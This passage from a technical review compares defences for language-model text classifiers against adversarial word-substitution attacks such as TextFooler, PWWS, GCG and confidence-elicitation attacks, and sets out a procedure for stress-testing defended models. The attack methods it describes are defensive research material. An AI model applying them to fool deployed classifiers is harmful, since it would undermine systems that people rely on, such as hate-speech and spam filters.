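Suppose N is 4 and an altered review has a similarity of 0.8 to its own pretrained features and 0.4 to each of the other three. The scores are 4, 2, 2 and 2, so the softmax gives the correct match a 71% share. If every review in the batch had the same share, L_info would be 0.34 and the bound 1.39 − 0.34 = 1.05. If fine-tuning reduced the correct match's similarity to 0.5, its share would fall to 35% and the bound to 0.35.

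Using texts with the same label in each batch avoids a conflict between the contrastive loss, which pushes different texts' features apart, and classification, which brings texts with the same label together. If a batch contained both labels, the contrastive loss would spread the features over the whole space rather than only within a class. Dropping this restriction lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.2 points in the eight comparisons that Dong, Lin and colleagues report.

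The full training loss adds L_info to ASCC's objective:

```
L(x)  +  β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) )  +  α · L_info
```

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary ASCC training. The frozen copy receives only unaltered texts because its features may be unreliable for inputs unlike those in pretraining.

### How much RIFT recovers

Each entry gives accuracy in percent after ordinary fine-tuning, ASCC and RIFT.

| Data and model | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
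|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 93.1 / 78.1 / 78.3 | 38.1 / 74.8 / 77.2 | 40.7 / 68.3 / 70.1 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 94.9 / 80.1 / 84.2 | 42.1 / 70.3 / 73.5 | 45.6 / 63.3 / 66.3 |
| SNLI, BERT | 89.2 / 79.4 / 80.5 | 40.1 / 75.7 / 77.5 | 19.4 / 72.9 / 74.3 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 91.3 / 87.1 / 87.9 | 43.4 / 82.6 / 83.5 | 20.4 / 79.9 / 81.1 |

RIFT raises accuracy under attack in every row, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Dong, Lin and colleagues chose the α that gave the best robust accuracy, which could overstate the gain. But every other value of α they report for BERT also beat α = 0 under both attacks, so the gain doesn't depend on one setting.

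RIFT raises clean accuracy by 4.1 points for RoBERTa on IMDB and by about one point on SNLI. For BERT on IMDB, the paper gives two figures for the same ASCC baseline, 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in another, so the gain there is either 3.7 or 0.2 points. The higher figure is more plausible, since 74.6% would be slightly below the same model's accuracy under the genetic attack.

Forgetting may explain part of the clean accuracy lost under ASCC, but preserving features with RIFT recovers little of it, and less than half in every row. Training on mixtures of word vectors is still more likely to be the main cause, since A2T training, which uses real words, did not reduce BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB.

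In the same table, undefended RoBERTa is more accurate than undefended BERT under both attacks on both datasets. After ASCC training, RoBERTa is 4.5 to 5 points less accurate than BERT under attack on IMDB but about 7 points more accurate on SNLI. Attack success rates help explain the difference. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeds about equally often against the two defended models (4.7% for BERT and 5.2% for RoBERTa), so RoBERTa's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. On IMDB, the attack succeeds on 4.2% of texts against defended BERT and 12.2% against defended RoBERTa.

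Even with RIFT, BERT and RoBERTa were still less accurate than the small ASCC-trained LSTM under both attacks on IMDB. A defence can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged until ordinary fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, for example, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) remove the dominant direction from the pretrained model's output features and generate no adversarial examples.

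### Word substitution across model sizes

A study of model size should compare models from the same family, because they share an architecture and usually much of their pretraining data. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* with three open families: Google's T5 and Meta's OPT and Llama. They fine-tuned each model to output the label as text.

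Their attack resembles FGPM. It uses the gradient to find an influential word, collects similar words as candidates and chooses the one that moves the text's vector furthest along the gradient. It then repeats the search on the altered text. The table gives attack success rates in percent. MRPC is a set of sentence pairs, and the model classifies each pair by whether its two sentences mean the same thing.

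| Model and parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5, 220 million | 94.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5, 3 billion | 64.4 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
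| OPT, 350 million | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 16.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 16.4 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Larger T5 and OPT models are usually harder to fool. In both families, the largest model does better than the smallest on every dataset except SST-2. But the improvement is uneven, and it is small for OPT given that its largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. The two Llama models hardly differ in robustness.

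Some of the T5 figures should be read with caution. The IMDB results for the 11-billion-parameter model are identical to those in another table for Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training. That table lists an attack success rate of 47.5% for the ordinary model, which would make the benefit of size on IMDB clearer. On AG News, the model's clean and attacked accuracies imply a success rate of 8.1%, not the reported 15.3%.

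Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models such as OPT and Llama, which predict each word from the words before it, are more robust than encoder–decoder models such as T5. The gap is very large on IMDB, but it reverses on DBpedia, where the two largest T5 models are more robust than every OPT and Llama model. On IMDB, the attack changed only 3% to 9% of the words in reviews for OPT and Llama, and 7% to 14% for T5. The attack may have succeeded against OPT and Llama only on the reviews that were easiest to attack, or its search may have worked poorly on those two model families.

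Some of the substitutions are also invalid. In one published example, the attack changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". Resisting such edits is useful, but it isn't the same as recognising synonyms.

Turbal and colleagues checked this with different attacks. They fine-tuned models on sets of 600 texts to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. In a second condition, they first trained each model on 12,000 texts from a related task. The next table averages their results over the three tasks and over two attacks, TextFooler and A2T. Clean accuracy is for direct fine-tuning, without the related task.

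| Model and parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success, direct fine-tuning | Attack success, related task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million | 74.4% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT, 340 million | 71.9% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa, 125 million | 76.1% | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 78.0% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2, 117 million | 73.7% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 74.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
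| GPT-2, 762 million | 76.2% | 44.2% | 44.8% |

With direct fine-tuning, model size makes no consistent difference to robustness. Attack success averages higher for the larger BERT model in Turbal and colleagues' figures, although they write that it fell with size. The extra training made every model easier to fool on average, but it did less harm to the largest model in each family, which ended up a modest 2 to 4 points ahead of the smallest. GPT-2, a decoder-only model, has no large advantage over BERT and RoBERTa.

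### Separating size from everything that changes with it

A larger model usually has higher clean accuracy, which raises its attacked accuracy even if attacks succeed just as often. For OPT on IMDB, attacked accuracy rises from 66.4% for the smallest model to 80.2% for the largest. The formula from the first section divides this gain into two parts:

```
smallest model:                          86.2% × (1 − 0.230)  =  66.4%
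higher clean accuracy, same success:     94.3% × (1 − 0.230)  =  72.6%
higher clean accuracy, lower success:    94.3% × (1 − 0.150)  =  80.2%
```

Of the 13.8 points, 6.3 come from better classification of ordinary reviews and 7.5 from fewer successful attacks. Both parts matter in practice, but only the second shows greater resistance to the attack.

Models with high clean accuracy can also have basic weaknesses. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters to recognise duplicate questions. All were over 89% accurate on the ordinary test set, but accuracy was as low as 51% on CheckList, a set of simple tests of skills such as handling synonyms and negation. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on several tests fell by 10% at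 a larger size. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

Gupta and colleagues also tested sentiment classifiers on IMDB contrast sets, in which small edits to a review change its correct label. The best model classified 95.7% of the edited reviews correctly. Tests like this can show whether a larger or adversarially trained model resists synonym swaps only because it also ignores edits that change the correct label.

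Researchers often fine-tune large models differently from small ones, commonly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In Yang, Zheng and colleagues' tests on IMDB, LoRA changed attack success rates by less than half a point, and storing the weights at lower precision changed those rates by at most two points. Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only for models above a billion parameters. Attacks on those models had average success rates of 49.5% to 55.9%. The larger models look less robust than the smaller ones, but size may not be the reason, because the training method also changed.

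How a model gives its answer affects robustness more in small models. Yang, Zheng and colleagues compared OPT models that write the label with versions that have a classification head, an added layer with one output per label. In the smallest model, the head raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 90.7% but also raised the attack success rate from 23.0% to 31.5%. In models with at least 1.3 billion parameters, the two versions' attack success rates differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a classification head gives the attack a clearer direction, so the difference may be partly due to a more effective attack.

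Training data can make a model more or less robust. Flan-T5 is T5 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions on many tasks. The attack fooled it more often than ordinary T5 at four of five sizes on IMDB. Yang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that training on similar review datasets made it react more strongly to particular words. However, *PromptRobust* (2023) found that models trained on human-written instruction data resisted attacks better than models without it. Its attacks alter the instructions given to the model instead of the text to classify, so the results may not conflict. *PromptRobust* also suggests that a model may give the right answer despite the altered words because it memorised a public test set during pretraining.

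### Adversarial training at different sizes

The studies of model size above test models with no defence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) also uses adversarial training on classifiers of different sizes. The classifiers are built on Pythia, an open family made for research, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a stronger family from Alibaba. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds them to the end of a text, leaving the original words unchanged.

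Without a defence, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost 100% of IMDB reviews and the largest on less than 20%. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Each round of adversarial training added 200 new examples targeting the current model to a pool of earlier ones. The model then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the clean data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. They kept any initial advantage in robustness, but training did not increase it.

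The relation between examples and computation may well carry over to word substitution, because the training loop resembles online augmentation. Running a model once takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 118 times as much as BERT with 110 million. Even if the larger model needed only half as many adversarial examples, generating them would take about 59 times as much computation with the same number of queries per example.

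The success rates themselves don't carry over to word-substitution attacks. GCG can add any tokens and leaves the original evidence for the label in the text. A word-substitution attack can use only listed synonyms, but it removes the words the classifier relied on. Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained models may have learned to ignore strange endings, which would not help against synonyms.

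Their transfer tests show the same limit. They trained models against adversarial tokens added at the end of the text, then tested them with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones benefited less. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. A defender against word substitution faces a similar problem when the attacker uses a different synonym list from the one used in training, and these results give little reason to expect size alone to solve it.

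Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, doubling both the attacker's computation and the defender's adversarial training favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating from attacks that add tokens, the researchers suggest that it could eventually disappear.

### Large language models as classifiers

A developer can also ask a large language model to classify a text without fine-tuning, but swapping in a synonym can still change the prediction. *CluCERT*, by Wang and colleagues, illustrates this with a text whose predicted sentiment changes when "polite" replaces "thoughtful".

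These models are harder to attack with the methods described so far, because a chat service may return only an answer and not the probability of each label. TextFooler and PWWS then have no score to guide the search. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) gets around this by asking the model how confident it is, and uses the answers to guide word substitution. It compares this attack with methods that need only the label:

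- SSPAttack first replaces many words, until the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can and looks for closer synonyms for the rest, while keeping the wrong label.
- TextHoaxer also starts from a heavily altered text, then uses counter-fitted embeddings to represent the changes as a matrix that it can work on.
- Self-Fool asks the target model itself to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, and tries up to twenty times.

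A low success rate for TextFooler against a model that hides its scores may therefore show only that the attack lacks information.

In *PromptRobust*, larger models used through prompts were not reliably more robust. T5-large was about as robust as ChatGPT on the datasets tested. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the 70-billion-parameter version usually did best on ordinary prompts, but the 7-billion and 13-billion versions sometimes beat it under attack. The attacks altered instructions, so these results are only indirect evidence about altered reviews or news items.

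Recent tests of word substitution still include small models. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) runs TextFooler and BERT-Attack on BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 models with 110 to 250 million parameters. It tests BERT on sentiment and RoBERTa on question answering, so its results don't show which of the two is more robust. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks much larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on four classification tasks, but a language model decides how to alter each text, which is a broader approach than choosing from fixed substitution sets. A non-exhaustive search found no word-substitution tests of the frontier models of 2026, so how well those models resist a direct attack of this kind is an open question.

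Tests on saved adversarial examples can't settle the question, for the reason that Si and colleagues' random-seed experiment showed. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of the IMDB examples that TextFooler had built against the undefended model, yet a new TextFooler attack fooled it on most reviews. The same caution applies when AdvGLUE or the later AdvGLUE++ is used to test a model that its examples did not target. Yang, Zheng and colleagues mention an early evaluation of ChatGPT that was based on AdvGLUE.

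## Comparing the defences under the same attacks

Zhou et al. and Dong et al. both ran the genetic attack without its language-model filter against an LSTM on IMDB. Accuracy was 77.2% with Zhou et al.'s DNE and 76.7% with Dong et al.'s ASCC. This half-point difference isn't enough to rank the methods, because each team used its own code and drew its own 1,000 test reviews, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.6 points. DNE, unlike ASCC, also makes random mixtures when it classifies a text, which can mislead an attack.

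Both papers also tested an LSTM trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), so its results show how closely the two set-ups agree. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| LSTM on IMDB | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, in the DNE paper | 76.8 | 72.2 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| IBP, in the ASCC paper | 76.8 | 59.6 | 64.7 | – |
| DNE | 88.2 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
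| ASCC | 82.5 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 76.7 |

The IBP results are identical in two columns, perhaps because both teams copied them from Jia and colleagues, who published the same 64.7%. Under PWWS, the IBP results differ by 12.6 points, far more than chance would explain. DNE's lead over ASCC under PWWS is 5.2 points, so it could disappear if both models were tested against the same version of the attack.

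The two papers also use different forms of adversarial training as their baselines. Under the filtered genetic attack, the baseline scored 56.6% in the DNE paper and 72.5% in the ASCC paper. DNE therefore beat its baseline by 23.9 points and ASCC by 6.5, although the two defences have almost the same accuracy.

### The rules of a common test

Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked every version under the same limits. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, a greedy attack that in its usual form also misspells words. An attack had to stay within these limits:

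- at most 50 synonyms per word;
- changes to at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB;
- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder;
- a query budget of 50 times the number of words in the text.

Li and colleagues chose the synonym limit by raising it until BERT's accuracy almost stopped falling. The query budget is about 2,200 queries for an average news item and 10,400 for an average film review. TextFooler averaged 317 and 488 queries respectively against undefended BERT, so the budget probably stopped few of its attacks. They left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks, which did poorly within the budget and took a long time.

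No defence was allowed to use the attacker's synonym sets. Defences that classify several random versions of a text had to average the model's raw scores instead of taking a vote.

The next table gives accuracy in percent. TF, TB and BA stand for TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Adversarial data augmentation is the offline method described earlier, and MixADA is another name for AMDA. PGD and FreeLB shift word vectors in directions that raise the loss, and FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB. RanMASK hides random words and combines the predictions for many masked copies, so it needs no synonym list.

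| Defence | AG News, clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB, clean | TF | TB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
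| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under attack in five of the six comparisons and loses no clean accuracy. Under TextFooler on AG News, it is 12.9 points ahead of augmentation, the next best method. The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where it comes fifth of the nine defences in the table, slightly behind ordinary FreeLB.

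Its lead on IMDB is less certain. All nine attack results for DNE, SAFER and RanMASK there are multiples of half a percentage point, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 test texts. Li and colleagues probably attacked these slower models on only 200 reviews. SAFER's results would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is larger than the gap between SAFER and FreeLB++ under any of the three attacks.

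Augmentation does well on AG News but adds less than 9 points on IMDB under TextFooler and less than 2 under BERT-Attack. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed set of adversarial examples covers too little of the search space for long texts.

DNE does better than ASCC in five of the six attack comparisons, by half a point to 16 points. Some of its advantage may come from the random mixtures. On IMDB, TextFooler made 1,223 queries per text against DNE and 646 against ASCC.

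Which method comes first on AG News depends on whether voting is allowed. With voting, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 78.6%, well above FreeLB++'s, and RanMASK's rises from 37.9% to 47.9%.

### Why more steps and a larger radius helped

PGD and FreeLB add a shift δ to the vectors of the whole text. They build it up in several steps, using the gradient g of the loss:

```
δ  ←  project( δ  +  α · g / ‖g‖ )        so that  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
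```

The step size α sets how far each step goes. If the total shift becomes longer than the radius ε, the projection shortens it to ε. PGD trains on the final shift, while FreeLB collects the gradients for the model's parameters at every step and then makes a single update. FreeLB therefore also trains on the intermediate shifts.

Suppose the step size α is 0.03 and the limit ε is 0.01. The first step exceeds the limit, and the projection shortens the shift to 0.01. Further steps can change the direction of the shift but not its length. Without the projection, 30 steps could move the text up to 0.9 from its starting point. FreeLB++ removes the projection and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

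Li and colleagues varied the radius on AG News. Each pair gives accuracy in percent under TextFooler, then under BERT-Attack.

| Radius ε | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 / 31.5 | 30.5 / 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 / 45.1 | 36.1 / 40.0 |
| 1, or no limit | 45.2 / 45.3 | 45.8 / 42.5 |

A larger radius helps both PGD and FreeLB against TextFooler, probably because replacing a word moves its vector much further than 0.01, and training within such a small radius doesn't prepare the model for that. Against BERT-Attack, the larger radius helps PGD but not FreeLB, which explains why FreeLB++ has no advantage there.

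More steps help only up to a point. Without the projection, FreeLB's clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps and its accuracy under attack was highest with 30. Each fell when more steps were added, and Li and colleagues suggest that the altered inputs had become too different from the original texts.

These results also weaken the case that FreeLB++ is better than the other methods. Li and colleagues tuned its settings on a development set but gave most other defences the settings from their original papers. Zhou and colleagues note that the original FreeLB work focused on generalisation rather than resisting attacks. PGD with no radius limit reached 45.2% under TextFooler, which would put it second in the main comparison instead of last among the defences. The other methods might also have improved with tuning.

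The ball-shaped region's success is surprising because Dong and colleagues found balls much less effective than convex hulls. In their tests, however, ASCC had trained on the same synonyms that the attacker used. A ball covers shifts in every direction, which helps when the attacker may use other synonyms. The model and the attack limits also differed, so the missing synonym list may not fully explain the result.

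### The dispute over synonym lists

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all build their training inputs from a synonym list, so they lose their main source of information when a benchmark withholds the attacker's list. Li and colleagues measured the effect on AG News by giving these defences the attacker's synonyms. The table gives accuracy in percent without the attacker's list, then with it.

| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger |
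|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 / 46.6 | 41.2 / 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 / 44.9 | 28.2 / 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 / 39.0 | 37.0 / 44.2 |

The attacker's list makes a large difference. Under TextFooler, DNE trails FreeLB++ by 22.8 points without the list and by 6.6 with it. SAFER nearly matches FreeLB++ under TextBugger, at 55.4% against 55.9%. But no method in the table overtakes FreeLB++, even with the list.

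The rule also favours augmentation. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, augmentation needs a known attack to generate its training examples, and those examples contain the attacker's substitutes. When the other defences are given the attacker's list, DNE and SAFER beat augmentation's 38.6% under TextFooler, and ASCC matches it. DNE therefore ranks above augmentation in this fairer comparison, though it ranks below it under the rule.

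Defenders don't control which synonyms an attacker uses. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and *S-GBT* criticise certified defences on the same grounds. This is a strong argument for testing with unknown synonyms, because a defence that works only against a known list may fail when an attacker uses a different one.

But the benchmark may be harsher on defenders than practice is. Its attacker's synonym sets came from counter-fitted vectors, while its defenders' sets came from ordinary GloVe vectors, which are worse at separating synonyms from antonyms. A real defender could use counter-fitted vectors too, since they are public. Still, about 70% of the words in the defenders' sets also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's sets covered 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

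A defender who prepares a good list without knowing the attacker's would probably score between the two figures in each pair. BERT-Attack is another test of this, because it takes its substitutes from a language model rather than from a fixed list that the defender could share. Under that attack, DNE and FreeLB++ are nearly equal on AG News, at 42.4% and 41.8%, but FreeLB++ is 12.9 points ahead on IMDB.

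No method always comes first, even when defenders know the synonyms. The Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) paper reprints older results for small networks, including those for IBP, ASCC and ATFL. Under PWWS on IMDB, IBP does best of the three with a CNN, and ASCC does best with a bidirectional LSTM. On Yahoo! Answers with a CNN, ATFL leads at 62.5%.

### Removing the dominant direction

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), Wang and colleagues introduce PURE, which changes how a pretrained model turns its word vectors into one vector for the whole text. PURE uses neither synonym lists nor adversarial examples.

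1. The model processes the text and produces a final vector for every token.
2. PURE finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest part of these vectors, using a fast approximate form of singular value decomposition.
3. It removes each vector's component in that direction.
4. It combines the remaining vectors by parameter-free self-attention, which weights them by their similarity without any trainable parameters, and then averages the results.

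If X is the matrix with one row per token, the third step is

```
X  ←  X  −  (X · v₁) · v₁ᵀ
```

Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which discards what the tokens share and keeps what distinguishes them. PURE does this removal separately for each text, both in training and in use, and trains the classifier in the ordinary way.

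Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit a few dominant directions and that spreading the information more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. They tested this with BERT on full test sets, using TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS with the TextAttack library's default settings. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and PURE, first on clean text and then under TextFooler. SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences, CR contains customer reviews, and SICK contains sentence pairs for natural language inference.

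| Data | Clean, ordinary / PURE | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | DNE | SAFER | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 / 90.9 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 30.4 |
| SUBJ | 97.4 / 96.8 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.5 | 32.9 | 67.9 |
| CR | 92.3 / 88.8 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 37.2 |
| MR | 85.6 / 85.6 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| MRPC | 84.4 / 82.2 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 17.2 |
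| SICK | 86.9 / 84.3 | 20.8 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 38.7 |

PURE performs best on every dataset except MRPC, where DNE does better under TextFooler. But DNE's clean accuracy on MRPC is only 73.0%, and its accuracy under TextBugger is 4.7%, compared with 16.3% for PURE. PURE's gains are large for a method that generates no adversarial examples, although TextFooler still succeeds on about two thirds of the SST-2 sentences that PURE classifies correctly before the attack.

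Wang and colleagues also compared PURE with offline augmentation on SST-2, using up to four adversarial examples per training text. The benefit of augmentation levelled off when the training set reached four to five times its original size, and it never matched PURE. On average over the three attacks, PURE lost 58% of its clean accuracy, compared with 82% for ordinary BERT.

PURE works less well on Qwen2.5, a model that reads text from left to right. Removing one direction raised its accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and had no effect under PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy to 13.2% under TextFooler and 21.9% under PWWS, but clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues think that the information an attack can exploit is spread over more directions in left-to-right models. In BERT and similar models, removing more than one direction sharply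 reduced clean accuracy.

### Has the order held?

The two studies rank the older defences differently. Under TextFooler, SAFER beats PGD on both of Li and colleagues' datasets, but PGD beats SAFER on all six of Wang and colleagues' datasets, and SAFER comes last of the four older defences on five of them. Both studies used the same benchmark software for these defences, so different code is unlikely to be the main reason. However, Wang and colleagues' texts are mostly single sentences or sentence pairs, and TextFooler's default settings don't cap the share of changed words, whereas SAFER's best results for Li and colleagues came on long reviews in which the attack could change only 10% of the words.

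The same defence can score very differently under the same attack in different studies. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports 49.9% accuracy for FreeLB on AG News under TextFooler, which is 18 points higher than Li and colleagues found and almost as high as their result for FreeLB++. On IMDB the two studies nearly agree, at 28.9% and 29.4%. Different training settings could explain the gap on AG News, since changing the radius alone changed FreeLB's accuracy by 15 points in Li and colleagues' tests.

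FreeLB++ remains a strong starting point. *DiffuseDef* (2024) adds an iterative denoising stage to models already trained with FreeLB++ or another defence, RSMI. It reports higher accuracy under three attacks than all the methods it compares on AG News, IMDB and QNLI, with a drop of 0.2 to 0.7 points in clean accuracy. Attacks also needed two to three times as many queries to succeed. This is evidence that a later method can improve on FreeLB++, but not that any older method has overtaken it.

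The two most striking results of 2025, for PURE and GBM, are harder to compare with those of other defences. Wang and colleagues did not compare PURE with FreeLB++, so their study can't show which is more robust. The GBM paper does include FreeLB++. Under TextFooler on IMDB, it reports 90.6% for GBM, 84.4% for Text-CRS (a certified defence) and 45.3% for FreeLB++. But GBM was tested on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, not the limits used in Li and colleagues' benchmark. SAFER scores 9.5% in the same table but 39.5% in that benchmark, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the defences.

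The 2025 benchmark by Wang and Lin left out DNE and ASCC, so it can't update their rankings. Newer studies also still compare against weaker versions of the older defences. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses the original FreeLB, with three steps and a radius of 0.15 to 0.6, as its adversarial-training baseline. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++ was about 20 points more accurate than the original on AG News under TextFooler, so a new method could beat FreeLB by a wide margin and still be less robust than FreeLB++.

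## Testing a defended classifier with stronger attacks

A benchmark that tests every defence under the same attack limits compares them fairly, but it can miss an individual defence's weak point. To measure how robust a particular classifier is, a tester has to keep strengthening the attacks until accuracy stops falling.

1. Draw about 1,000 test texts at random. Texts that the classifier gets wrong before any attack count as failures.
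2. Make sure that the classifier's scores can guide a search. This may mean averaging over random changes, replacing votes with averaged scores or correcting extreme confidence.
3. Run every attack afresh on the defended classifier. Include searches that work differently, such as greedy, best-first, genetic and gradient-based ones.
4. Keep doubling the query budget until accuracy hardly changes over two doublings.
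5. Add substitutes that the defence did not train on, and report the results for each substitution set separately.
6. Count a text as robust only if it survives every attack.
7. Have people label a sample of the successful adversarial examples, since wider substitution sets let in more words that change the correct label.

### Joint attacked accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right. Attack A fools it on 300 of them and attack B on 250, with 150 texts in common.

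```
under A:         900 − 300                =  600 texts, or 60%
under B:         900 − 250                =  650 texts, or 65%
under A and B:   900 − (300 + 250 − 150)  =  500 texts, or 50%
```

Joint accuracy depends on how many texts both attacks fool the classifier on. It would be 35% if there were no such texts, and 60% if A had fooled the classifier on every text that B did. Separate accuracies therefore give only a rough idea of joint accuracy. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++ kept accuracies of 51.5%, 55.9% and 41.8% on AG News under three attacks, so its joint accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41.8%.

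If a classifier's accuracy under attack is 50% on 1,000 texts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 points. Two defences tested on separate samples of that size would need to differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both on the same texts usually reduces the margin of error. If 80 texts survive the attack only with one defence and 50 only with the other, the difference is 3 points, with a margin of about 2.2.

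Ivgi and Berant attacked each text with both TextFooler and their best-first search, BFF. The table shows accuracy on IMDB, in percent, under each attack separately and under the two jointly.

| BERT's training | TextFooler | BFF | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 | 49.9 | 41.2 |
| Offline TextFooler | 77.5 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Online TextFooler | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Online BFF | 84.9 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

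Adding TextFooler to a test that already uses BFF lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by another 8.7 points, but lowers the accuracy of the model trained online with BFF by only 0.1. A joint test can therefore make a defence look better compared with the ordinary model. Online training with TextFooler improves accuracy over the ordinary model by 14.0 points under TextFooler alone, 19.8 under BFF alone, and 26.2 under both attacks together.

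### When more queries stop helping

Ivgi and Berant also plotted each attack's success against its query budget. TextFooler found many adversarial examples early and then levelled off, while BFF overtook it after a few hundred queries. TextFooler changes each word at most once, so it runs out of substitutions to try even when queries remain. An attack's success may therefore level off because its search is exhausted, even if the classifier has other weaknesses. This is why the procedure needs several kinds of search.

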